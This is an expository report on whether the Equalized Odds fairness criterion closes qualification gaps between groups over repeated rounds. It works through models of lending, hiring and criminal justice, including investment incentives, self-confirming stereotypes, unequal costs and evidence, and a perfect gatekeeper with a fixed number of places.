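# Does Equalized Odds guarantee long-term fairness? Equal error rates and group outcomes under feedback

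## What Equalized Odds requires and what long-term fairness means

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical predictions to decide whom to lend to, hire, admit or release. The predictions come from records of past cases, in which groups such as races or sexes differ in how often their members repay, graduate or reoffend. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how a decision rule should treat such groups. Much of this research uses statistical criteria, which are conditions on how often a decision maker accepts people and how often it errs in each group.

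Equalized Odds, one of the best-known fairness criteria, requires a decision rule to have the same error rates in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as a test of one rule on one population at one time. But decisions can change the people they concern. A loan can pay for a business, or it can end in a default that keeps the borrower out of credit for years. This raises the question of whether a decision maker who meets Equalized Odds in every round will also close the gaps in qualification rates between groups over time. Some researchers expect so, reasoning that equal error rates give members of every group the same incentive to qualify. Others have built models in which the gap persists or grows.

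### Three static criteria

Suppose a lender must accept or reject each applicant. An applicant is qualified if they would repay the loan and unqualified otherwise. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the lender accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. A lender with perfect foresight would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. A real lender has only imperfect evidence, such as a credit score, so its rates fall somewhere in between.

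Equalized Odds holds when both rates are the same in every group. Write Y = 1 for a qualified applicant, Ŷ = 1 for an acceptance and A for the applicant's group. With two groups the condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

In other words, once we know whether an applicant is qualified, knowing the applicant's group doesn't help predict the decision. Equal Opportunity is a weaker criterion that covers only the case y = 1, so true positive rates must match but false positive rates may differ. Every rule that meets Equalized Odds therefore also meets Equal Opportunity. However, a result about one criterion doesn't necessarily hold for the other, because a lender looking for the most profitable rule will usually pick a different one under each. Demographic parity ignores qualification and requires equal acceptance rates: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) =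 Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). All three criteria are static because one checks them on the population in a single round.

Hardt and colleagues proposed Equalized Odds as a replacement for demographic parity, repeating two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised in 2012. The first is that it does not ensure fairness. A lender could select qualified applicants in one group and accept people roughly at random in the other, and still satisfy demographic parity by accepting the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on the second group. The second objection is that demographic parity rules out perfect decisions whenever qualification rates differ. If 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay, a lender who knew exactly who would repay and lent only to them would violate demographic parity. The same lender would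 satisfy Equalized Odds, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups.

Equalized Odds is also what Hardt and colleagues call an oblivious criterion, meaning that whether a rule meets it depends only on the joint distribution of the true outcome, the group and the decision (or the score behind the decision). An auditor can therefore check it without seeing the applicants' features or the formula. Hardt and colleagues illustrated the limits of such criteria with two imagined cases. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant record, such as past financial activity, with group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. The first looks like profiling, while the second does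 not, at least not obviously. Yet they constructed numerical versions of the two cases in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. They concluded that neither meeting nor violating the criterion proves whether a rule is fair. The limitation also matters for long-term fairness, because whether a loan changes someone's later ability to repay is a causal question that can't be answered from the joint distribution alone.

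### How a decision maker meets Equalized Odds

The 2016 paper also introduced a post-processing method, which adjusts the decisions based on a trained predictor without changing the predictor itself. Any decision rule for one group can be plotted as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical. A lender who accepts nobody is at (0, 0), and one who accepts everybody is at (1, 1). Lowering the credit score cutoff from the highest score to the lowest traces a curve between those corners, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A lender who chooses at random between two cutoffs can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The achievable error rates for the group therefore fill the convex hull of its curve, which is the region inside a string pulled tight around it. *Fair Classification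 by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) still starts from this description.

If the score predicts less well for a group, that group's curve is lower and its region smaller. Equalized Odds requires every group to be at the same point, so the lender has to choose a point where all the regions overlap. The best choice lies on the upper-left edge of the overlap. To put a group there, the lender may need two cutoffs, rejecting everyone below the lower one, accepting everyone above the upper one, and accepting those in between with a fixed probability. The cutoffs and the probability generally differ by group. Equal Opportunity only requires the groups' points to be at the same height, which the lender can achieve with one fixed cutoff per group.

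The effect is easiest to see when the predictor outputs only yes or no. Suppose its false positive rate is 0.2 in both groups, but its true positive rate is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other. The lender can randomly divide applicants in the better-predicted group so that, out of every 35, it follows the prediction for 30, accepts 1 regardless of the prediction, and rejects 4 regardless of the prediction. That group's true positive rate falls to 0.8 and its false positive rate stays at 0.2. This satisfies Equalized Odds without improving the decision for anyone in the worse-predicted group.

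Hardt and colleagues accepted that such a rule must classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to classify. They saw some merit in this, since the decision maker bears the loss and can respond by collecting better data. They estimated that loss on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouping people by race and assuming a lender who profits from applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, Equal Opportunity 92.8%, Equalized Odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single cutoff, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

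The method is still used. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets. They found that post-processing the most accurate available predictor balanced accuracy and equal error rates at least as well as every other method they could feasibly test. The software library Fairlearn implements the method, with warnings that accuracy often drops significantly and that the user must know each person's group when a decision is made.

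### Equal error rates and unequal acceptance

Equal error rates do not produce equal acceptance rates. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and the lender's true positive rate is 0.8 and false positive rate 0.2 in both. For every 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are these:

| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 300 |
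| Qualified and accepted | 480 | 240 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 80 | 140 |
| All accepted | 560 | 380 |
| Share of accepted who are unqualified | 14% | 37% |

The acceptance rates are 0.56 and 0.38, a gap of 0.18. The size of that gap follows a simple rule. If q is a group's qualification rate, its acceptance rate is

q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR = FPR + q × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under Equalized Odds these are the same for both groups, so subtracting one acceptance rate from the other removes the lone FPR and leaves (TPR − FPR) times the difference in q. The first factor is the incentive to qualify, the amount by which being qualified raises a person's chance of acceptance. The second is the qualification gap, the difference between the two groups' qualification rates. Here they are 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is 0.18.

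McNamara (2019) proved this identity in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. If decisions are better than chance but imperfect, the incentive to qualify lies strictly between 0 and 1. If qualification rates also differ between groups, Equalized Odds always yields an acceptance gap that is smaller than the qualification gap but greater than zero. It therefore falls between demographic parity, which would remove the acceptance gap, and a rule that reproduces the full qualification gap. As decisions become more accurate, the incentive moves towards 1 and the acceptance gap widens towards the qualification gap.

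The result also implies that an imperfect rule that reproduces the whole difference between groups must violate Equalized Odds. McNamara illustrated this with records of 7,214 criminal offences from Broward County, Florida. A standard model predicted average reoffending rates of 55.2% for African-American defendants and 40.7% for others, close to the observed 54.1% and 39.9%. Among people who did not reoffend, however, its average predicted risk was 47.8% for African-Americans and 36.2% for others.

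McNamara also showed that if each group's error rates differ from the overall rates by no more than a small proportion, the acceptance gap stays within a band around its value under exact equality. In the lending example, a tolerance of 5% gives a band from about 0.13 to 0.23.

"Equalized outcomes" in this theorem refers to the decisions people receive. The theorem takes the qualification gap as given, and the gap is still 0.3 after the lender has made its decisions.

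### Feedback and the qualification gap

How the 0.3 changes over time depends on feedback, the effect of today's decisions on who is qualified (or on what data exist) in later rounds. Lending is the standard example. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks wealth, which grows when a borrower repays, and also assumes that members of a group the lender keeps rejecting gradually stop applying. With either kind of feedback, the lending in the table above looks less even-handed. The lender treats equally qualified people the same in both groups, but 37% of the loans in the lower-rate group go to people who will default, against 14% in the other.

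In this report, long-term fairness means that the gap between groups' qualification rates shrinks to zero over repeated rounds. The usual framework comes from *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020). It defines a group's qualification rate as the probability that a member is qualified at a given time, and an equilibrium as a state in which these rates stop changing. The rates can still differ between groups at equilibrium. If they settle at 0.6 and 0.3, for example, a lender could meet Equalized Odds indefinitely while the gap remains.

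Other authors use the phrase "long-term fairness" differently. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an umbrella term for fairness over any extended period. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), it means that a disparity in qualification rates, accuracy or true positive rates stays near zero in every round or approaches zero in the limit. If the disparity is in true positive rates, a lender who equalizes them in every round is fair in the long term by definition, whatever happens to the borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues also note that much earlier work minimized a disparity summed over time, or a discounted sum in which later rounds count for less. Neither approach requires the disparity to vanish.

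Even with the definition fixed, three questions about a criterion's effects are easy to confuse: whether the gap closes, whether the worse-off group improves, and whether that group fares better than it would have with no constraint. The lending example shows that the first two can have different answers. If a repaid loan adds one point to a credit score, a default removes one, and rejected applicants' scores stay the same, the average score rises by 0.40 points in the higher-rate group and by 0.10 in the lower-rate group. The worse-off group improves but falls further behind. If a default removes two points instead, that group's average falls by 0.04 points.

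To answer the third question, we have to compare outcomes with those under the unconstrained policy, the rule a lender would choose purely for its own return. Liu and colleagues call it active harm when a group's average score falls, and relative harm when the score ends up lower than it would have under the unconstrained policy. A group can suffer relative harm while its scores are rising. Zhang and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for the gap, asking whether it settles at a smaller value with a constraint than without one. A criterion could do well on that measure without ever bringing the gap to zero.

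### What a guarantee would have to cover

Equalized Odds guarantees long-term fairness only if the gap goes to zero for every population the claim covers, from any starting rates, and under any rule that meets the criterion. The guarantee fails if the gap persists in even one of these populations, so it can't be established by collecting examples in which the gap closes.

Equalized Odds alone does not guarantee long-term fairness. A lender who rejects everyone has a true positive rate of 0 and a false positive rate of 0 in each group, and so satisfies Equalized Odds. But borrowers then have no incentive to qualify, and their records don't change. Hardt and colleagues mention constant rules like this one as trivial solutions, which they exclude in practice by seeking the most accurate rule that meets the criterion. A guarantee of long-term fairness needs similar conditions on the lender. It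 also needs a response rule, an assumption about how acceptance or rejection changes a person's later qualification, because Equalized Odds does not restrict how many people in each group are qualified.

The 2016 paper contains no response rule. It assumes a single known distribution over outcomes, features and groups, and finds the best rule for it. This was normal at the time. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, observe that the classic results on conflicts between fairness criteria also hold people's behaviour fixed. Hardt and colleagues discuss the decision maker's incentive to predict better, but not applicants' incentives to become qualified. It would be unfair to fault them if Equalized Odds fails to produce long-term fairness, because they never claimed it would.

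The general claims now common in the literature also need to be read with care. Gohar and colleagues write that static criteria often fail to guarantee long-term fairness and may even amplify discrimination, and Valdrighi and colleagues make a similar claim about fairness at each round. Both cite Liu and colleagues, who studied demographic parity and Equal Opportunity over a single round of lending. Their results are good reason to doubt that static criteria in general guarantee long-term fairness, but they did not study Equalized Odds, which also requires equal false positive rates and so limits how a lender can equalize true positive rates.

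## The case for Equalized Odds: equal incentives

Supporters of Equalized Odds supply the missing response rule by treating qualification as an investment. People train for a job, for example, when doing so raises their chance of acceptance enough to justify the time and money. On this view, groups' qualification rates diverge when decision makers reward qualification more reliably in one group than in another, and equal error rates remove that difference.

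### The investment rule

The comparison each person makes is simple, and Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, build a model of repeated decisions on it. Let w be the reward for acceptance and C a person's cost of becoming qualified. The decision maker accepts qualified people with probability TPR, so someone who qualifies can expect w × TPR − C. Someone who doesn't qualify can expect w × FPR, because the decision maker also accepts some unqualified people by mistake. Qualifying is worthwhile if

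w × (TPR − FPR) > C.

The term in brackets is the incentive to qualify. False positives reduce it because they reward people who did not invest.

Let G(c) be the share of a group whose cost is below c. The group's qualification rate in the next round is then G(w × (TPR − FPR)). Under Equalized Odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. If they also have the same reward w and the same distribution of costs, their qualification rates are equal.

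The lender from the previous section has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, so the incentive to qualify is 0.6 if the reward is 1. If costs are uniform between 0 and 1, 60% of each group have a cost below 0.6 and therefore qualify. The group that started with a qualification rate of 0.3 doubles it in a single round. This closes the gap in qualification rates, which also closes the gap in acceptance rates.

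The gap closes this fast because each round of the model brings new people, and the previous qualification rate affects their decisions only through the decision maker's rule. If past defaults or parents' poverty raised the cost of qualifying, G would depend on history.

The argument depends on equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, so it doesn't apply to Equal Opportunity. Suppose the lender accepts 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, but 20% of unqualified applicants in one and 50% in the other. This meets Equal Opportunity, yet the incentives are 0.6 and 0.3. With the same costs as before, two identical groups would end up with qualification rates of 0.6 and 0.3.

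Equalized Odds is also stricter than the argument requires in another way, since only the difference between the two rates matters. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same incentive as rates of 0.8 and 0.2. But everyone would rather belong to the group with the higher rates, because its members have a better chance of acceptance whatever they do. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, use this kind of comparison to justify the full criterion. They call a rule envy-free if nobody who knows their own circumstances, but not yet the decision, would prefer to be in another group. They prove that a rule for yes-or-no decisions is envy-free exactly when it meets Equalized Odds, provided people's preferences don't depend on their group. The equivalence fails with three or more possible decisions, as when a lender can offer a large loan, a small one or none.

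Envy-freeness compares people who have the same costs, so it doesn't depend on how many people in each group have high costs. A rule can therefore be envy-free even when one group qualifies much less often than another.

### Self-confirming stereotypes

The case for equal incentives is strongest when groups differ only because decision makers treat them differently. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed how this can happen even when no employer is mistaken or hostile. In their model, employers assign each worker to either a basic job or a demanding, better paid one. An employer can't observe whether a worker is qualified for the demanding job. It sees only the worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test result or an interview, which is equally informative for both groups. The employer gains from assigning a qualified worker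 to the demanding job and loses from assigning an unqualified one, so it requires a higher minimum signal from a group when it expects fewer of that group's members to be qualified. Workers consider these standards when deciding whether to invest in becoming qualified. In equilibrium, the resulting qualification rates match what the employer expected.

An example shows how identical groups can end up with different outcomes. Suppose a test has three results: pass, fail and unclear. Only qualified workers can pass and only unqualified workers can fail, but 60% of qualified workers and 20% of unqualified ones get an unclear result. The employer loses four times as much on an unqualified worker as it gains on a qualified one, so it accepts an unclear result only if the worker is at least 80% likely to be qualified. The reward is again 1, and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in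 both groups.

| | Employer expects 80% to be qualified | Employer expects 40% to be qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is qualified | 92% | 67% |
| Decision on unclear results | Accept | Reject |
| True positive rate | 1 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0 |
| Incentive to qualify | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share who then qualify | 80% | 40% |

The employer's beliefs about both groups are correct because its own standards made them so. No single worker in the second group can change this by investing. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out that the outcome is also wasteful, since there are equilibria in which firms correctly expect more investment and both firms and workers do better.

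Equalized Odds rules out the pair of outcomes in the table because the true positive rates differ (1 and 0.4). When the signal is equally informative for both groups, the natural way to meet the criterion is to apply one standard to everyone. Both groups then face the same incentive, and the same share of each qualifies. Liu, Wilson and colleagues observe the same in their model, where any hiring policy leads to equal qualification rates if qualified people look alike across groups and unqualified people do too.

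However, a common standard does not determine which qualification rate the groups will share. Suppose the employer in the example must treat unclear results the same way in both groups. If the groups are equal in size, 82% of all workers with unclear results are qualified, so the employer accepts them and the lower group's qualification rate rises to 80%. If the lower group makes up 60% of the workforce, the figure is 79%, just under the employer's requirement. The employer then rejects everyone with unclear results, and the higher group's rate falls to 40%. Either outcome persists once reached.

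It is unclear how much of the inequality we observe arises this way. Patty and Penn acknowledge in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that the model doesn't explain why employers and workers came to coordinate on an otherwise irrelevant trait. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020) cites some evidence against weak incentives as the cause of the wage gap between black and white Americans, in support of a different mechanism. Coate and Loury themselves studied a different remedy, equal hiring rates, and found that it can fail to remove a stereotype.

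Unequal incentives can also arise without pessimistic employers. In *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, Penn and Patty (2025) found that a rule designed purely for accuracy can encourage a behaviour, such as obeying the law, in one group and discourage it in another, even when the data are very good. A decision maker who cares more about behaviour than accuracy may choose quite a different rule.

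### Why minimizing crime equalizes error rates

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, showed that such a decision maker can arrive at Equalized Odds without caring about fairness. They describe their model in terms of criminal justice, but note that it also applies to lending and employment. The positive decision is now a conviction, so the true positive rate is the share of offenders the court convicts and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people it convicts.

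A person gets a benefit ρ from committing a crime, suffers a penalty κ if the court convicts them, and gets ω from staying innocent. They commit the crime if

ρ − κ × TPR ≥ ω − κ × FPR, or equivalently TPR − FPR ≤ (ρ − ω) / κ.

The left side of the second inequality is the deterrent, which is how much committing the crime raises the chance of conviction. It has the same form as the incentive to qualify. The benefits and penalties on the right side can differ between groups, for example if one has less access to legal work. The court sees each person's group and a noisy signal of guilt, whose distribution depends on what the person did, not their group. Before anyone acts, the court commits to a rule that minimizes the total number of crimes.

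Their theorem is that this rule has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The proof takes four steps:

1. The court may use a separate rule for each group, so it minimizes total crime by minimizing crime within each group.
2. A stronger deterrent never increases crime. The court should therefore make TPR − FPR as large as possible in every group.
3. Convicting people who show a signal s adds the probability of s among offenders to the true positive rate, and the probability of s among innocent people to the false positive rate. The deterrent is largest if the court convicts exactly when s is at least as probable among offenders as among innocent people.
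4. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's benefits or penalties. Since the signals are equally informative in every group, the court uses the same rule for all of them, and the error rates are equal.

The result contrasts with a well-known argument for a common threshold on estimated risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed in 2017 that if behaviour is fixed, a court that wants to minimize a weighted sum of its mistakes should convict everyone whose estimated probability of guilt exceeds a common threshold. To estimate that probability, the court starts from the crime rate in the person's group and then updates on the evidence. The same evidence therefore leads to a higher estimated probability of guilt for a member of the higher-crime group.

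To see the difference, suppose 10% of one group and 20% of the other commit crimes. Signals follow a normal distribution in each case, with the average for offenders two standard deviations above the average for innocent people. At these crime rates, the two rules give the following results:

| | Offenders convicted | Innocent people convicted | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict if guilt is more likely than not, 10% group | 46% | 2% | 0.44 |
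| Convict if guilt is more likely than not, 20% group | 62% | 5% | 0.58 |
| Crime-minimizing rule, both groups | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |

Under the common risk threshold, an innocent person in the higher-crime group is about two and a half times as likely to be convicted as one in the other group. Deterrence is also weaker in both groups than it could be. Jung and colleagues explain this by noting that people control their conduct but not their group. A court that considers group membership bases its verdicts less on conduct, which distorts people's incentives.

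The theorem ignores the harm that wrongful convictions do to the people convicted. In the table, the crime-minimizing court convicts 16% of innocent people, because in this model wrongful convictions matter only insofar as they weaken the deterrent. At the cutoff, the evidence points equally towards guilt and innocence, so the estimated probability of guilt is the group's crime rate. In the first group, the court therefore convicts some people who are only 10% likely to be guilty. A court that also gave weight to the harm of wrongful convictions would have to consider how many innocent people each group contains, and its best rule would generally differ between groups. The theorem is easier to accept for decisions in which a false positive does little harm to the person, such as hiring.

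Jung and colleagues extended the model to include police who decide how often to inspect each group and want as many successful inspections as possible. The court's best rule still equalizes error rates among the people the police inspect. Provided the police inspect both groups, they keep shifting effort towards the one with more crime until the two crime rates are equal. This unequal policing closes the gap, but it also gives an innocent person in the more heavily policed group a greater overall chance of conviction, even though the court's error rates are equal.

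### Unequal costs

Without those police, the crime-minimizing rule generally leaves a gap in crime rates, because the groups face the same deterrent but may respond to it differently. Groups may also respond differently to the same incentive to qualify. Suppose the incentive is 0.6 and the reward is 1, but costs are uniform between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 1.5 in the other. Then 60% of the first group have a cost below 0.6 and qualify, compared with 0.6 / 1.5 = 40% of the second. These rates persist for as long as the costs and the rule stay the same.

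This gap can arise without any stereotype. A lender who expects fewer qualified applicants in the second group is right, and would still be right after years of lending under Equalized Odds. In a related paper, *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, Krishnamurthy and Edlin conclude that stereotypes about disadvantaged students can persist under group-blind admissions when they result from social inequality, and that removing them would perversely require a higher admission standard for the disadvantaged.

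The decision maker could close the gap by giving the groups different incentives, but this would violate Equalized Odds and could make the overall outcome worse. If the court in Jung and colleagues' model already deters both groups as strongly as its evidence allows, it can equalize their crime rates only by deterring the lower-crime group less, which increases total crime.

Penn and Patty (2026) proved a general version of the problem. Suppose one group's costs are higher in the sense that, at every cost level, a smaller share of its members fall below that level. Then no informative rule with equal error rates can close the gap unless the reward for acceptance also differs between groups. In the example above, the second group would need a reward of 1.5 for its rate to reach 0.6. They note that governments already vary consequences in this way through means-tested benefits and fines scaled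 to income. They don't recommend it in general, because people who receive the same decision would be treated differently.

The result doesn't apply if neither group's costs are higher throughout. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in the first group, and with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in the second. (A negative cost means the person would comply without an incentive.) If the reward multiplied by the incentive equals 2, then 84% of both groups comply. Penn and Patty stress that such cases aren't just coincidences, since a small change in either cost distribution still leaves a point where the two rates match. But the decision maker has to choose an incentive that reaches that point. If the product is 1 instead of 2, the rates are 69% and 50%, and if it is 3, they are 93% and 98%. In another of their examples, the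 rates match only if the decision maker penalizes compliance, and then only 16% of each group comply.

A more direct remedy is to reduce the costs. In the lending example, a subsidy that cut every cost in the second group by a third would give it the same costs as the first, and the gap would then close under the existing rule. Liu, Wilson and colleagues studied such subsidies. They distinguish them from paying for things like test preparation, which improve a person's score without making them better qualified. They proved that reducing costs throughout a group creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, even when no rule can classify the group perfectly.

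The proof does not show that the group will reach the better equilibrium. Liu, Wilson and colleagues also simulated subsidies using the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had analysed, with invented cost distributions. Reducing the average cost for black borrowers usually raised their qualification rate, but when the average cost was below 0.35, the rate began to cycle from round to round and its average fell. Large subsidies for one group also lowered the rates of others. The simulated lender could adjust its rule after each subsidy and did not have to meet Equalized Odds.

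### Unequal evidence

Coate and Loury assume that the signal is equally informative for both groups. If it isn't, a single standard no longer produces equal error rates. Patty and Penn illustrate this with an example from Chouldechova and Roth. Applicants from the majority hire tutors for a university entrance test, sit it several times and report only their best score, while applicants from the minority do not. The same score then means different things in the two groups.

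Patty and Penn describe a simple test that shows the consequences for incentives most clearly. Qualified people either pass or get an unclear result, and unqualified people either fail or get an unclear result. Within each group, unclear results are equally common among the qualified and the unqualified. Suppose the test gives a clear result to 80% of one group and 50% of the other. An employer who accepts every pass and rejects every fail creates an incentive of 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, regardless of how the employer treats unclear results. If the reward is 1 and the cost of qualifying is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both groups, the qualification rates are 0.8 and 0.5.

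To meet Equalized Odds, this employer would have to ignore some of the clear results in the better-tested group. The other group's test doesn't provide enough information to raise the incentive there above 0.5, so the two rates would meet at 0.5 or lower. That closes the gap, but at least 30 of every 100 people in the better-tested group stop qualifying, and nobody in the other group gains.

Jung and colleagues found that their theorem no longer supports Equalized Odds in such cases. A court that wants to minimize crime still gives each group the strongest deterrent that the evidence allows, so the deterrent differs between groups if that maximum does. Even if the maximum is the same, the error rates may differ. Jung and colleagues give an example in which the noise in one group's signal has a lopsided distribution and the noise in the other's has the mirror image of it. The best rule deters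 both groups equally, but it makes more false convictions in one and more false acquittals in the other.

They also compared fairness constraints for a family of signal distributions that includes the normal, assuming that one group's signal is noisier relative to the effect of crime on it. Equalizing only the false positive rate, or only the false negative rate, led to less crime than equalizing the deterrent, but all three constraints led to more crime than having none. Equalized Odds equalizes both error rates, and therefore the deterrent, so it leads to at least as much crime as equalizing the deterrent alone.

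Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion requires people to respond rationally to the rule, the court to observe signals at the same rate in every group, and the signals to depend on conduct alone. They consider the second and third conditions unlikely to hold exactly. They suggest using unequal error rates as a diagnostic. If people do respond rationally, unequal rates mean either that the rule is a poor one for reducing crime or that something is wrong with the evidence. If the problem is the evidence, they would look at how it is produced before constraining the rule.

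Low expectations of a group may cause the poor evidence about it. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), workers' investment decisions shape the signals an employer uses to assess them. This can lead to an equilibrium in which some groups don't invest because nobody expects them to, and the quality of the evidence about them helps keep them from investing.

### Better evidence and separate rules

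A rule that identified qualified people perfectly would give every group an incentive of 1, the highest possible, and everyone whose cost was below the reward would qualify. Liu, Wilson and colleagues proved that when such a rule exists and groups have the same costs, this outcome is the only equilibrium in which anyone is qualified.

A nearly perfect rule is almost as good as a perfect one. Suppose both types of error can be kept to 1%, the reward is 0.8, costs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the decision maker gains as much from a correct acceptance as it loses from a wrong one. For a single group that starts with a qualification rate between 10% and 90%, the theorem implies that the rate settles at 72% or more, out of a possible 80%.

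Equal incentives are harder to sustain when different evidence identifies qualified people in different groups. Referees, for example, tend to describe competent men and women in different terms. Liu, Wilson and colleagues modelled an institution that could classify either group perfectly with a rule designed for that group, but must use one rule for both. The angle between the two ideal rules measures how far apart they are. At 36 degrees, a rule designed for one group gives that group an incentive of 1 and the other group 0.6. A rule halfway between them has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, so each has an incentive of 0.8.

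The halfway rule meets Equalized Odds and leads to equal qualification rates, but an unconstrained institution won't stay with it. Liu, Wilson and colleagues assume that the institution gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one. It therefore prefers the rule designed for whichever group has more qualified members. If one group gets slightly ahead, the institution moves to that group's rule, the other group's incentive to become qualified falls, and the lead grows. The institution also earns more at either unequal equilibrium than at the equal one. This supports making Equalized Odds a requirement, because the institution has no reason of its own to keep error rates equal.

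Separate rules for each group would be better still in this case. Each group would have an incentive of 1 under the rule designed for it, and the error rates would again be equal. Forbidding the institution from considering group membership would therefore make one or both groups worse off.

Separate rules lose this advantage when even a group's own rule cannot classify its members perfectly. In the credit-score simulations with uniform costs, moving from one rule to separate rules raised qualification rates among white and Asian borrowers and lowered them among black and Hispanic borrowers, with all changes under three percentage points. With other cost distributions, the effects were much larger and depended on where each group started. A lender that sets a rule for one group alone may respond to a low qualification rate with a standard so strict that few people in the group invest, as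 in Coate and Loury's account of stereotypes.

A very high qualification rate can weaken incentives too. If everyone in a group is qualified, the lender does best to accept them all without looking at the evidence. A lender who did this in every group would meet Equalized Odds, just as one who rejects everyone does, and the incentive to qualify would again be zero. In the next round nobody would have a reason to qualify, and the qualification gap would be zero because nobody in any group was qualified.

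## The case against a guarantee: gaps that persist or grow

In the investment model, past decisions don't affect how hard it is for anyone to qualify. Critics of Equalized Odds have studied groups whose past does affect this, through wealth, contacts or the example of neighbours. In some of their models, the gap between groups persists or grows even though the decision maker meets Equalized Odds exactly in every round.

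According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of the field is that fairness in each round may not produce fairness over the whole period. The two models that follow are about Equalized Odds itself, unlike Liu, Dean and colleagues' study of lending.

### A perfect classifier with a fixed number of places

In *Dynamic fairness*, Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) imagined a gatekeeper, such as a bank or an employer, that never makes a mistake. It has n places and accepts the n people with the highest scores, who are exactly the people who would succeed if accepted. Its true positive rate is therefore 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

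Scores in each group follow an exponential distribution, in which most people score low and a few score very high. If a group's mean score is μ and the cutoff is θ, the share of the group above the cutoff is exp(−θ/μ). This share is both the group's qualification rate and its acceptance rate. After each round the group's mean changes as follows:

new μ = (1 − α) × μ + β × exp(−θ/μ)

The leak α is the fraction of the score that people lose each round, for example to living expenses. The gain β is what each acceptance adds. In lending, a loan gives people resources they can use to increase their group's wealth. Paaßen and colleagues also apply the equation to bail, where jailing people may cut social ties in their community and weaken its trust in the state, so that more of its members offend later.

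Their example has 100 people in one group, 200 in the other, 50 places, a leak of 0.5 and a gain of 5. Suppose the mean scores start at 1.5 in the smaller group and 2 in the larger. The gatekeeper needs a cutoff at which

100 × exp(−θ/1.5) + 200 × exp(−θ/2) = 50,

which gives θ ≈ 3.28. It accepts 11.2% of the smaller group and 19.4% of the larger. The new means are 0.5 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.112 = 1.31 and 0.5 × 2 + 5 × 0.194 = 1.97. Repeating the calculation gives:

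| Round | Mean, smaller group | Mean, larger group | Qualified, smaller group | Qualified, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 11.2% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 9.2% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 6.4% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.09 | 3.2% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.22 | 0.6% | 24.7% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 2.34 | 0.0% | 25.0% |

By the fifth round, the smaller group receives less than one of the 50 places on average. The means approach 0 and 2.5 and return to these values after small disturbances.

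The gap in means grows whenever the gain times the difference in acceptance rates exceeds the leak times the difference in means. In the first round, these products are 0.41 and 0.25. For exponential scores, Paaßen and colleagues show that even a very small lead grows if there are places for less than 1/e (about 37%) of the population. The example has places for 17%. With more places, a small lead fades, but a large one can still become permanent, because the state in which one group has nothing remains stable as long as the other group can fill every place.

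Once a group has no qualified members, its true positive rate is zero divided by zero, so one could say either that the gatekeeper meets Equalized Odds trivially or that the criterion no longer applies. The counterexample holds under either reading, because both rates are well defined in the first few rounds, while the gap is growing.

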